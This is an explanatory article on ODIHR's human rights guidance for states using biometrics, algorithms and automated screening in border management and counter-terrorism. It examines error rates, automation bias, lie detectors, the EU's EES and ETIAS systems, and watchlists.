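# ODIHR's human rights work on AI in policing, counter-terrorism and border control

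## What is ODIHR, and on what authority does it judge states' use of AI?

The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) is the human rights and democracy office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It is based in Warsaw and best known for observing elections. It also advises governments on facial recognition, fingerprint databases, automated risk scores and other tools that help police, border guards and counter-terrorism agencies decide whom to stop, search or turn away. This guidance is not legally binding. The fullest version is *Border Management and Human Rights* (2021), a policy brief that grew out of online meetings in June 2020 with more than 80 participants, including UN experts, border agencies, academics and civil society groups.

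The OSCE has 57 participating States, from the United States and Canada across Europe to Central Asia and Mongolia. It began in the Cold War as a forum for East and West to discuss their tensions. According to Euronews' *OSCE summit seeks its new presidency amid improbable unanimity* (2026), it is the world's largest regional security organisation, and one of the few that still have both Russia and Ukraine as members.

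### Human rights as part of security

The OSCE divides its work into a politico-military dimension, an economic and environmental dimension, and a human dimension, which covers commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The division is based on comprehensive security, the idea that human rights belong in security policy because a state that abuses its own people is not secure. In its 2021 border brief, ODIHR applies this idea to counter-terrorism and calls security and human rights "not competing but mutually reinforcing objectives". In this view, protecting life is itself a human rights duty, and agencies that target people unfairly lose the trust of the communities they need. In *Supporting civil society to strengthen democracy and guarantee human rights and security*, part of its annual report for 2025, ODIHR also argues that rights violations can become grounds for further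 terrorism.

This is plausible over the long run, but in the brief ODIHR supports it with ministerial declarations rather than measurements. It also cannot hold for every individual measure. A border agency that kept every traveller's fingerprints forever, for example, would probably catch some people it would otherwise miss. If rights and security never conflicted, nobody would need the proportionality test that ODIHR applies to such measures.

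### Where the mandate comes from

ODIHR's authority comes from political promises, called "OSCE commitments", that the participating States adopted by consensus. These are not treaty obligations, and ODIHR has no founding treaty. The earliest commitments are in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states, including the Soviet Union, put respect for human rights on the same list of principles as the inviolability of frontiers. At Copenhagen in June 1990, the participating States called the protection of rights "one of the basic purposes of government", a phrase ODIHR quotes in its 2026 overview of its human rights work. Later that year they set up a small Office for Free Elections in Warsaw, and in 1992 they widened its task and renamed it ODIHR.

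The Moscow Document of October 1991 matters most for surveillance. The states agreed in it that human dimension commitments are a direct and legitimate concern of all of them, and not exclusively an internal affair of the state concerned. A government that accepted this cannot consistently dismiss criticism of its police databases as foreign interference. Paragraph 24 commits the states to protecting private and family life, the home, correspondence and electronic communications from arbitrary intrusion by the state. Its wording does not depend on any particular technology, and ODIHR cites it in connection with biometric and passenger data.

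Ministers later gave ODIHR more specialised tasks. In December 2001, after the September 11 attacks, they adopted the Bucharest Plan of Action, which brought ODIHR into counter-terrorism, chiefly to help states with legislation. ODIHR now describes this mandate as technical assistance and advice on keeping counter-terrorism measures within human rights law, so it can advise states but not supervise them. A 2003 decision at Maastricht made ODIHR a collection point for states' information and statistics on hate crime, and a 2009 decision at Athens strengthened the reporting arrangements.

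All these texts are too old to mention AI. ODIHR cites no human dimension commitment specific to AI in the 2021 border brief, its 2026 overview or its web page *Human rights and new technologies*. Such a commitment would most likely appear in these sources, although a very recent one could be missing. The web page lists ODIHR's own aims as clear safeguards, human oversight and open public debate.

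The participating States' commitments on security are much more specific than their commitments to respect rights. ODIHR records that they have committed to issue machine-readable travel documents containing biometric data, and to set up national systems for Advance Passenger Information, the passport details that airlines send to border authorities before arrival. Much of ODIHR's work on technology spells out what the general commitments to respect rights require when states run these systems.

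### What the office can and cannot do

Besides publishing policy briefs, ODIHR reviews draft and existing laws when authorities, parliaments, ombudspersons, courts or OSCE field offices ask it to. In its annual report for 2025, ODIHR (2026) counted 38 published legislative reviews, more than in any earlier year. It also convenes experts and can send written submissions to UN bodies preparing reports or standards.

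ODIHR also trains officials on request. Over two decades it has given more than 60 courses on human rights in counter-terrorism to about 1,200 people, or roughly one person a year for each participating State. In 2025, 15 people in Belgium and 14 in Kosovo took its advanced course.

ODIHR cannot issue a binding order, compel an agency to hand over documents, or fine anyone. The OSCE comes closest to investigating a state without its consent through the Moscow Mechanism, which lets a group of ten states send experts to examine a particularly serious threat to human rights in another state. ODIHR cannot start this process itself, and the experts cannot enter the state without its permission.

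ODIHR's inability to compel states probably matters more for its work on AI than for its older work. ODIHR has monitored nearly 150 public assemblies in 36 states over 15 years, and a monitor at a demonstration can see how the police behave. A monitor can't observe a risk-scoring program in the same way, because the agency or its supplier holds the code, the training data and the error rates, and ODIHR can only ask for them.

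The OSCE's *Border Management and Human Rights* web page, the download page for the 2021 border brief, carries a disclaimer that the OSCE does not necessarily endorse the views in the document unless the OSCE is explicitly named as the author. The named publisher is ODIHR. The disclaimer looks like standard legal caution and doesn't retract anything in the brief, but it does mean that the brief can't be cited as the agreed position of 57 governments.

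### Is the advice too weak to matter?

Critics of the OSCE can point first to ODIHR's dependence on funding from the governments it judges. Any participating State can block the OSCE's annual budget, and for five years several did. Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026), in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock*, reported that Russia withheld its consent mainly because of disagreements over ODIHR's activities. The United States then threatened to leave the OSCE, demanded cuts of more than 10% and a return to "core functions", and criticised election monitoring, according to The Star's *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years* (2026).

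The deadlock ended in March 2026 with a smaller budget. Liechtenstein put it at €123.1 million, 10.9% below the 2021 level, and said more than 100 of about 2,000 OSCE staff were due to leave. The Italian Delegation to the OSCE's *OSCE 2026 Unified Budget approved* (2026) reports an 8.1% cut for the autonomous institutions, which include ODIHR, but gives no separate figure for ODIHR. On the day of the vote, the European Union praised ODIHR's work "despite budgetary and staffing" constraints in the EEAS's *EU Statement in response to the Report by the Director of ODIHR* (2026).

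The OSCE (2026) announced agreement on the 2027 budget on 27 November. Russia's envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, said that the budget totals €123.2 million and keeps spending on the "humanitarian institutions", whose political activity Moscow complains about, at the 2026 level. He added that Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters had listened to its remarks, as Mamrov (2026) reported in *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро*, for the Russian state outlet Vesti. Russia is an interested party, but if Polyansky's account is right, ODIHR has a flat budget after a cut, and one of its sharpest critics helped set it.

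The problem remains despite two budgets in one year. Kantaria (2026), in *Consensus or Collapse?*, argues that the consensus rule leaves the OSCE open to another impasse, and recommends more voluntary contributions, provided that donors do not tie the money to their own preferences. That condition is hard to meet. For example, ODIHR is running a project with the EEA and Norway Grants from March 2026 to February 2027. It serves 15 states, all EU members, and deals with trafficking, hate crime victims, the rule of law and Roma leadership. None of the four strands is about surveillance technology, and none of the money goes to Central Asia.

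The best argument for ODIHR's authority is that it applies standards set by others. One source is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty to which every participating State except the Holy See is a party. Article 17 protects privacy, Article 26 guarantees equality before the law, and Article 2(3) requires an effective remedy for violations. Forty-six of the 57 states are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind them. In *Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), which ODIHR cites, the court found the blanket retention of fingerprints and DNA profiles incompatible with the right to privacy.

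This answers only part of the objection. Eleven states are outside that court's reach, among them the United States, Canada, Belarus, the five Central Asian states and, since 2022, Russia. The treaties are also general, so a government can accept Article 17 in full and still dispute what ODIHR thinks it requires of a particular database. Many of the detailed recommendations in the 2021 border brief rest on reports by UN special rapporteurs, opinions of a Council of Europe data protection committee, and research by campaigning organisations, which can be persuasive but are not binding. The reply therefore works well for the basic legal test but less well for the specific advice ODIHR derives from it.

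### The test for interfering with a right

Most rights that surveillance affects, including privacy and freedom of movement, are qualified, which means a state may restrict them for good reason. ODIHR sets out the conditions, and a measure has to meet all of them, as when a border agency wants to store travellers' fingerprints.

- **Basis in law.** A law must authorise the storage. An internal instruction or a contract with a supplier is not enough.
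- **Legitimate aim.** The agency must pursue a proper purpose, such as preventing terrorist offences.
- **Strict necessity.** If checking the prints and deleting them at once would serve the purpose, the agency may not keep them.
- **Proportionality.** The gain must justify the harm, including the harm to the great majority of travellers, who are under no suspicion.
- **Non-discrimination.** The burden must not fall on people because of ethnicity, religion or another protected characteristic.

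Even a restriction that passes these tests must not destroy the essence of the right. Necessity and proportionality usually decide the hard cases, because most governments can pass a law and name an aim. In *Schwarz v Stadt Bochum* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the storage of fingerprints on a passport chip because it went no further than was needed to prevent passport fraud. ODIHR stresses that this reasoning holds only while authorities use the prints to check the passport and its holder. Storing the prints centrally or searching them against watchlists would need separate justification.

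Absolute rights, by contrast, cannot be weighed against other interests. No emergency or gain in security can justify torture, or sending a person to a country where they face a real risk of it. An AI system that led to such a return would therefore be unlawful however accurate it was.

ODIHR also counts the right to dignified and non-discriminatory treatment when crossing a border as absolute. This is more contestable, partly because ODIHR relies on guidelines from the UN human rights office and a 2005 OSCE decision, neither of which is a treaty. Human rights law also does not treat every difference in treatment as discrimination. Visa rules routinely distinguish by nationality, and ODIHR accepts that border management may do so as long as the effect is not discriminatory. Even if the ban on discrimination is absolute, deciding whether a distinction breaches it means asking whether the distinction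 has an objective and reasonable justification, which involves a good deal of weighing.

### The technical terms

Biometric data are measurements of bodily characteristics, such as fingerprints or facial images, that a system uses to recognise a person. Software turns each measurement into a numerical template and compares it with other templates.

**Verification** means checking whether two samples come from the same person. At an automatic passport gate, for example, software compares a photograph of the traveller's face with the image on the passport's chip. **Identification** means searching a database for a person's record. Police might compare a face from a station camera with 50,000 photographs of wanted people.

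Either process can produce a **false match**, a wrong finding that two samples belong to the same person; ODIHR uses the term "false acceptance". The opposite error is a false rejection. A false match becomes more likely as the database grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. At the passport gate, an impostor has one chance in 100,000 of getting through. In the police search, an innocent person who is not in the database goes through 50,000 comparisons. If *p* is the error rate, *N* the number of photographs, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about 39%. The figures are invented, but they show that software with a low error rate in verification can still produce false matches often when an agency uses it for identification.

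The usual safeguard is to have an officer check the result. **Automation bias**, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other information and one's own judgement, weakens this safeguard. An officer who sees an alert may look for reasons to confirm it, and the check then adds little more than formal approval.

ODIHR uses **profiling** to mean making assumptions about how a person will behave based on their characteristics or past behaviour. Profiling becomes discriminatory, and unlawful, when it treats people as suspect because of protected characteristics or traits that stand in for them. Software can pick up such stand-ins without anyone intending it. ODIHR gives the example of an algorithm that learns from its data to classify everyone above a certain height as male. The same can happen when a risk profile for irregular migration flags travellers with little schooling. The rule doesn't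 mention ethnicity, but in a country where one ethnic group has had far less access to schools, it will mostly flag members of that group.

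## What does ODIHR ask of states that use biometrics and algorithms on migrants and travellers?

The 2021 border brief draws on four sessions held in June 2020, on passenger data, biometrics, algorithmic decisions and watchlists, and each subject became a chapter. Interpol and the EU border agency Frontex took part, but ODIHR lists no technology suppliers, which may be one reason the brief is stronger on law than on how well particular products work.

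The chapters on biometrics and algorithms explain how an ordinary check, such as a fingerprint scan or a visa form, can do lasting harm. Errors cause some of this harm, but much of it would happen even if the technology worked perfectly.

### Collecting, reusing and sharing biometric data

Once a state has a fingerprint database, it can easily search it for new purposes. ODIHR warns that availability alone tends to widen use, which is often called function creep. One of its examples is Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. The EU created it to work out which member state should handle an asylum claim, and later opened it to the police. (The brief dates police use to 2009, but the European Commission only proposed it that year, and police gained access in 2015.) Police can therefore search the fingerprints of people who asked for protection, but not those of most citizens.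 Theft of biometric data is also worse than theft of passwords, because people can't change their fingerprints.

Collecting biometric data can itself cause harm. In the EU, people must give fingerprints to apply for asylum, and in some states refusing can lead to detention or physical force. ODIHR points to documented incidents in which the force allegedly amounted to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. It asks states to guarantee "free and informed consent", especially for migrants and asylum seekers. This is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to give fingerprints, because someone who would lose the chance of asylum by refusing cannot consent freely, even if the state explains the process clearly. The more workable parts of the advice are the absolute ban on degrading treatment and the duty to tell people what data the state takes, why, and how long it keeps them.

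ODIHR tells states not to share asylum seekers' biometric data with their country of origin, a principle it takes from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. The government an asylum seeker fled is usually the most dangerous recipient of the data, because it may punish them if they return or persecute relatives who stayed behind. This is one of the brief's best-supported recommendations, because it doesn't depend on any error rate. But the data can easily reach that government through an intermediary, so a promise not to share it gives little protection unless it binds everyone who receives a copy. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had passed to Myanmar data that UNHCR had collected from Rohingya refugees, though UNHCR replied that it had asked the refugees for consent.

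### Unequal error rates

ODIHR says that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and darker-skinned people, and the most with darker-skinned women. It cites two studies for this but doesn't give their figures, and the studies measured different things.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. This is good evidence that developers had neglected some faces. But a passport gate checks whether two photographs show the same person, and a program that is bad at guessing sex could still do that well.

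In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms on more than 18 million images. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. With most algorithms, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, lowest for Eastern Europeans, and higher for women than for men. False rejections varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three. Algorithms developed in East Asia tended to do better on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data were part of the cause. ODIHR accepts that more diverse data may help.

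The harm from a false match depends on the kind of check. At a passport gate, a false match lets an impostor through, so a high rate in one group is mainly a security weakness. Honest travellers are harmed there by false rejections. In a search against a list of suspects, a false match harms an innocent person. In the earlier example of a search through 50,000 photographs, an error rate of one in 100,000 gave an innocent person a 39% chance of a false match. For a group with a tenth of that error rate, the chance would be about 5%. ODIHR discusses both kinds of error at passport gates as if they had much the same consequences, which overstates its case against gates and understates its case against searches.

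NIST has continued its tests since 2019 and publishes error rates by sex, age and region of birth for the algorithms that developers submit. Accuracy has improved a great deal, but false match rates still differ between groups, and the size of these differences varies widely between products. A state therefore can't judge its software by the 2019 averages. It needs the results for the version it is buying, and then needs to test that version with its own cameras.

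### When past decisions feed future ones

An algorithm can also repeat past prejudice in results that look like new evidence. ODIHR gives the example of a visa system trained on data biased against certain nationalities. The system learns that these applicants are usually refused and recommends more refusals, which then go back into the data.

ODIHR cites a British example in a footnote. The Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly on the basis of nationality, and officials scrutinised those rated red more closely. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove went to court, arguing that refusals under the tool helped keep the same nationalities on the suspect list. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule, and promised a redesign without accepting the allegations.

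An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two countries each send 1,000 applicants, and 50 in each group should fail. Officials examine the first group closely and correctly refuse 40 of the 50. They check the second only briefly and correctly refuse 10. The next year's statistics show a refusal rate of 4% for the first country and 1% for the second, so the first looks four times as risky, although both had the same number of applicants who should have failed.

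An official who updates a list of nationalities by hand once a year can produce the same loop without machine learning. ODIHR rightly stresses that self-learning systems make bias hard to trace, but in the British case secrecy was a large part of the problem, because the Home Office would not publish the list. The "discrimination testing" that ODIHR recommends could also miss the bias, since the tool will look accurate if testers check it against past refusals. To find the bias, officials would have to examine a random sample of all applications equally closely.

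### What ODIHR forbids and what it allows

The recommendations differ a good deal in strength, although ODIHR does not rank them itself.

| Strength | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Never | Using algorithms to identify characteristics such as sexual orientation; discriminatory profiling; any use of biometric data that restricts an absolute right |
| Presumed high-risk | Every system that operates with biometric data, which therefore needs a thorough and independent human rights impact assessment |
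| Reconsider | Facial recognition and other biometric technology that may reinforce bias and lead to discrimination |
| Allowed with safeguards | Biometric systems that pass an assessment; algorithms that help decide on visas, travel permits and further checks |

ODIHR asks states to reconsider facial recognition. This is a weak request, because a government can reconsider the technology and still keep using it. ODIHR is firmer about "untested or inaccurate" tools, which it says states should refrain from using at borders, but it doesn't say how accurate a tool has to be.

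The brief ends with safeguards for all border technology. States should regulate it by law, be open about what they use, set up independent oversight, give people an effective remedy, and train border guards in human rights and the risk of bias. They should also require human rights due diligence and avoid spreading harmful technology through exports or development aid. *Human rights risks of using of new technologies in border management* (2024), a press release for World Refugee Day, repeats the main safeguards almost unchanged and announces regional courses to help human rights defenders monitor borders.

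Much depends on the human rights impact assessment, because it determines whether a system goes ahead. ODIHR offers no template, but its requirements suggest what an assessment might involve. For example, a border agency might want airport gates that compare a traveller's face with the photograph on the passport chip. Before buying anything, it would write down the purpose, perhaps shorter queues, and ask whether more staff would achieve the same. It would then find out whether the gates delete the live photograph after the comparison or send it to a central database, and who can search that database. Next it would test the gates on people of different ages, sexes and skin colours, in the airport's own lighting.

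External human rights experts, equality bodies and groups representing the affected travellers would take part throughout. The agency would publish the findings and then change the design, add a staffed lane for people the gate rejects, or give up the plan. After opening the gates, it would repeat the exercise regularly, since a software update can change the error rates.

ODIHR leaves it unclear who is in charge of assessing biometric systems. It wants the assessments to be independent, but its final recommendations assign them to those who develop, procure and operate the systems. An agency that has already announced new biometric gates has an obvious reason to find their risks acceptable. Independent experts can make that finding harder for the agency to defend, but ODIHR does not give them a veto.

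### Does human review work?

ODIHR's main safeguard for algorithmic decisions is human oversight. Tools must stay under human control, and an official must carefully examine any result that puts someone at a disadvantage. But ODIHR also says that automation bias creates problems that are "difficult to identify, let alone to correct".

The brief's main remedy is to train border guards to recognise the system's limits, their own prejudices and automation bias. This may not be enough. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. ODIHR's other safeguards, such as audits before and during use, are probably more reliable because they don't depend on the guard's alertness.

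Human review could still do some good if agencies designed it better. For example, officers could assess a traveller's documents before seeing the risk score, and managers could add known errors to the queue to see how many the officers catch, though ODIHR recommends neither. If officers almost never overrule the system, either it is extremely accurate or the review is a formality, and the planted errors would help show which.

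### Lie detectors and freedom of thought

Some border technology is designed to detect whether travellers are lying. In iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project piloted in several member states, an animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software analysed their faces for signs of deception. Ryan Gallagher and Ludovica Jona tried it for The Intercept in 2019 and immediately triggered a false positive.

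ODIHR considers lie-detection tools insufficiently reliable. Even a much better tool would wrongly flag many people, because most travellers tell the truth. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 travellers are lying and the software is right 85% of the time about liars and honest people alike. It catches 85 liars and flags 1,485 honest travellers, so about 95% of the people it flags are telling the truth.

ODIHR also objects to these tools on grounds of freedom of thought, and better software wouldn't answer that objection. Its 2021 brief only mentions freedom of thought and mental integrity, but *Think Again* (2025) discusses the issue in much more detail. Freedom of thought is generally understood as an absolute right, so a state can't weigh it against security. Following a 2021 report by Ahmed Shaheed, then UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, ODIHR says that it includes the right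 not to reveal one's thoughts and the right not to be punished for them, whether the thoughts are real or only inferred.

On this view, a lie detector is open to objection even if it works, because it exposes thoughts that the traveller chose not to share. If it fails, the traveller may also suffer for thoughts they never had. ODIHR applies this reasoning to lie detectors that use brain data in interrogations, and adds that eye tracking, voice analysis and facial emotion recognition also become problematic when used to infer mental states.

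But human border guards routinely infer mental states when they ask about the purpose of a trip or notice that someone looks nervous, and few people think this violates an absolute right. ODIHR acknowledges that the line between absolute protection and the weaker protection of privacy is unsettled. It lists criteria from academic work, including how severe the intrusion is, how vulnerable the person is, and whether the method bypasses their control over their own mind. Most of these would count against software that reads an asylum seeker's involuntary facial movements, but they don't yield a clear rule.

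*Think Again* was not written for borders either. Its first footnote excludes surveillance and military uses of AI, and a later one excludes borders and migration control. Its arguments can be extended to iBorderCtrl, but it is not ODIHR's guidance on border lie detectors.

### How the EU's systems compare

In 2021, ODIHR expected the EU's Entry/Exit System to start that year and its travel authorisation system, ETIAS, in 2022. Both took far longer.

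The Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps for non-EU nationals on short stays. Wahl's *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* (2026) explains that it records their facial image, fingerprints and passport data. The system began in October 2025, and the European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026) declared it fully operational on 10 April 2026 at all the EU's external border crossings except those of Cyprus and Ireland.

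Use of the EES has been less consistent in practice. Macdonald (2026) reports in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that border authorities have had to switch the system off when too many passengers arrive, and then collect no biometrics. A formal 150-day grace period ended on 6 September, according to Corry (2026) in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*. EU officials then informally let nine countries delay full checks indefinitely, according to Liang (2026) in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*. Liang (2026) also reports in *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* that by October, airlines and airports were asking for six changes, including more enrolment before travel.

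The system is a difficult case for ODIHR's necessity test because it stores biometrics centrally by design. Under the EU regulation behind it, the system normally keeps a traveller's data for three years, and police can consult them in cases of terrorism and serious crime. By April it had registered more than 52 million entries and exits and over 27,000 refusals, and almost 700 of the people refused were security threats, according to EUbusiness' *EU Entry/Exit System fully operational at Schengen borders*. That is roughly one security threat for every 74,000 crossings. This might justify the system if the threats were grave, but the totals can't show how many of these people an ordinary passport check would have stopped, or how many refusals were mistakes. Switching the system off at busy times makes it harder to argue that collecting every traveller's fingerprints is strictly necessary,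 though it doesn't prove that the system is unnecessary.

ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme, is not yet running. According to the Government of the Netherlands, people from 59 visa-exempt countries will need an authorisation to enter 30 European countries, and it will last up to three years. *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* (The Connexion) reported that the EU had planned to start the scheme in the last quarter of 2026 but removed that date from the official website. *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) described the delay as indefinite, and *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) reported that there was still no launch date by mid-October.

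According to the *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026), the system will check applications against EU databases on visas, border alerts, entries and exits, and criminal records. It will also compare them with risk indicators built from details such as age, nationality, education and occupation. ODIHR worries that education and occupation could reveal a person's religion, and that a question about past offences could penalise people from countries that criminalise homosexuality. These concerns come from a 2017 opinion by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency on the proposed regulation. The regulation the EU adopted in 2018 is narrower. Applicants must give only their level of education and job group, and disclose only convictions for listed serious offences. The regulation also forbids automatic refusals, so an official must examine every flagged application. This formally meets ODIHR's demand for human review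 but does not address automation bias.

The EU AI Act of 2024 is more permissive than ODIHR on several points. ODIHR presumes all biometric systems are high-risk, but the Act exempts those that only verify identity, such as passport gates. The Act does treat many other migration tools as high-risk, including those that assess travellers' risk or help examine asylum and visa applications. Their operators must arrange human oversight, and public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights, though the Act does not oblige them to consult the people affected. ODIHR asks for openness, but migration authorities register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

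Lie detectors are also in the high-risk category, so a border agency may use one if it meets the conditions. The Act bans inferring emotions only in workplaces and schools. ODIHR notes that ban in *Think Again* but does not discuss its absence at borders, which the paper sets aside.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act as adopted gives AI components of the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS until the end of 2030 to comply, if they are in service before August 2027. If the delays continue, ETIAS could miss that cut-off and would then have to comply from the start. Its risk indicators may not count as AI, since officials write them and the Act generally excludes software that only follows rules set by people. ODIHR's advice covers them either way, because it applies to algorithms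 in general.

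## How does ODIHR assess automated screening for terrorism?

UN Security Council Resolution 2396, adopted in December 2017, requires states to screen travellers for terrorism. States must set up systems for Advance Passenger Information (API), airline booking records and biometric data, and keep watchlists of "known and suspected terrorists". The resolution also encourages them to share the information they collect.

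These duties are legally binding, unlike the OSCE's own commitments, so ODIHR can't advise a state to do without passenger screening altogether. In the 2021 border brief, ODIHR uses the resolution's requirement that states comply with human rights and refugee law to question how much data they collect, whom they list and what they do after an alert.

### From booking to alert

Suppose a woman books a flight from Tbilisi to Vienna for herself and a friend. The booking creates a Passenger Name Record (PNR), which contains their names, itinerary, contact details and form of payment, and perhaps their seats and meals. At check-in, the airline collects Advance Passenger Information (API) from her passport, including her date of birth, nationality and document number. The airline sends the data to the authorities. They compare it with watchlists and police databases, and may also look for patterns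 they associate with terrorism or crime. Some systems check each passenger at check-in, so a border agency can respond before boarding.

ODIHR's first objection is that passengers give the details in their passenger name records (PNR) to buy a ticket, not to help the police. These details can also reveal more than passengers intended. A meal request may suggest a passenger's religion, and a companion or earlier trips may suggest their sexual orientation or political opinions. ODIHR says states should not collect or process sensitive data as PNR. An agency can easily delete meal requests, but it can hardly screen passengers without their names and itineraries, so the rule reduces such inferences without preventing them.

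Mistakes in the data are another problem. Travellers and travel agents type in PNR data by hand, and usually nobody checks it. Even a misspelt name in the API data could stop someone from boarding.

States also keep the data long after the flight. When ODIHR wrote the brief, Canada kept them for three and a half years, the EU for up to five and the United States for 15. The EU masked passengers' identities after six months, but authorities could reverse the masking, so ODIHR treats masked records as personal data that still need a time limit.

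ODIHR is more concerned when software predicts behaviour. A traveller wrongly matched to a watchlist can prove her identity with her passport, but a risk score is much harder to disprove because it is a claim about what she might do. According to Statewatch, a group that monitors state surveillance, authorities also use travel data to create new risk profiles, and apply these schemes to crimes other than terrorism. If the traveller is a dissident, her government could use the advance data to stop her from leaving before she can seek asylum.

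### Getting onto a watchlist and off it

The brief is strictest about listing people for crimes they might commit, as the watchlist planned for ETIAS would. ODIHR says that a listing must be linked to an actual and measurable threat and supported by sufficient evidence of involvement in an actual offence. Many states already make it a crime to plan an attack or train for one, so a security service could still list people who are doing either before an attack takes place. The rule would mainly protect people whom a state would otherwise list because of their friends, their opinions or a computer's prediction.

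ODIHR also wants states to tell people promptly that they are on a list and why, and to let them apply for removal and go to court. This is reasonable for a travel ban, which the person will discover anyway. It is harder to apply to covert alerts in the Schengen Information System, a database shared by European police and border guards, because an alert for discreet checks is useless once the person knows about it. ODIHR recognises that secrecy undermines people's ability to challenge a listing, but it doesn't explain who should contest a secret one. An independent reviewer with access to the file could do so.

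Even a successful challenge may not help abroad. ODIHR cites the case of Youssef Nada, a businessman living in Campione d'Italia, a tiny Italian enclave in Switzerland. The UN put Nada on its terrorism sanctions list in 2001, and Switzerland later barred him from crossing its territory, which in effect confined him to the enclave. Swiss prosecutors dropped their investigation in 2005, but the UN kept him on the list until 2009. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy. The court held that, although the UN listing was binding, Switzerland should have used whatever latitude it had to soften the effects.

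ODIHR proposes that removal from one country's list should trigger a review in the others. It also notes a recommendation that listings expire unless the state renews them. In 2010, a UN expert suggested a limit of 12 months. Expiry dates are probably the better safeguard because they don't depend on one government accepting another's judgment, but they only work if every state that copies an entry also copies its expiry date.

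### Sharing data with other governments

Under Resolution 2396, states are to check travellers regularly against the databases of Interpol, the international police organisation. Interpol issues red notices asking police worldwide to find and arrest a wanted person, and states can also circulate requests called diffusions. Governments have used both against their critics abroad. ODIHR acknowledges that Interpol has strengthened the commission that hears complaints, but still considers the potential for abuse high.

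ODIHR says a state should assess another government's record on human rights and data protection before sharing data with it. A state may become complicit if it receives information probably obtained by torture, or sends information that will probably be used to violate someone's rights. A state can follow this advice when it negotiates with one partner, but it has far less choice within Interpol, to which nearly every government belongs. For Interpol, ODIHR mainly asks states to "remain vigilant" about requests from governments with poor records.

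The UN helps to spread these systems through its Countering Terrorist Travel Programme, which offers governments goTravel, software for processing API and PNR data. In 2023, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, found that the programme showed a "troubling lack of investment and commitment" to human rights. Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*, an article by staff of Statewatch and the campaign group Privacy International, adds that the programme has no human rights monitoring of its own and relies on national systems of redress. The software apparently contains no AI yet, but the UN has indicated that the next version may.

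The article's main example is Azerbaijan, an OSCE participating State that received UN legal advice and opened a passenger information centre in 2022. Amnesty International later reported that the government had imprisoned 300 political activists. The article accepts that goTravel didn't directly enable this and is not yet in operation there, so the case is better evidence of how the UN chooses its partners than of what the software does. The article's broader warning about watchlists is more persuasive. If governments exchange their own watchlists directly, a listed person can't turn to Interpol's commission or to the UN ombudsperson who reviews listings related to Al-Qaeda, because neither has authority over those lists.

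### How often would an alert be right?

ODIHR warns of wrongful alerts but doesn't estimate how common they are. In an invented example, a million people travel, and 50 of them are rightly on a watchlist. A screening system finds 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

- Correct alerts: 50 × 0.9 = 45
- False alerts: 999,950 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are correct: 45 ÷ 1,045 ≈ 4%

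As with the lie detector, most of the people flagged are innocent, so an alert alone is a poor reason to detain someone or keep them off a plane. Someone has to check it. An officer can clear most mistaken name matches by comparing dates of birth and photographs, but has nothing so definite to compare when the alert is a high risk score. Automation bias is therefore likely to do more harm with risk scores.

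The system still narrows the search a great deal, since about one in 23 of the flagged travellers was rightly listed, compared with one in 20,000 of all travellers. Whether it is strictly necessary depends on other facts, such as whether an ordinary passport check would have caught the same 45 people, whether a false alert means a five-minute delay or a night in a cell, and how long the state keeps everyone else's data. These figures hold only if all 50 people on the list belong there.

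### Vague definitions of terrorism

That assumption fails where the law defines terrorism too broadly. ODIHR (2025) addressed this in a November submission to Ben Saul, Ní Aoláin's successor as UN Special Rapporteur. It asks states to follow Security Council Resolution 1566 of 2004 and treat an act as terrorism only if it meets three conditions:

1. It involves taking hostages, intending to kill or seriously injure people, or lethal or serious physical violence.
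2. The perpetrator intends to terrorise the public or a section of it, or to force a government or international organisation to do something or refrain from it.
3. It is an offence under the international conventions on terrorism or, alternatively, a serious crime under national law.

Several laws that ODIHR has reviewed are much broader. It criticised Kazakhstan's reference to "complicat[ing] international relations" and Uzbekistan's to "socio-political destabilization" because governments could use such terms against strikes, civil disobedience or political opponents. ODIHR also doubts that states should have special laws against "extremism", since the term can cover peaceful opinions.

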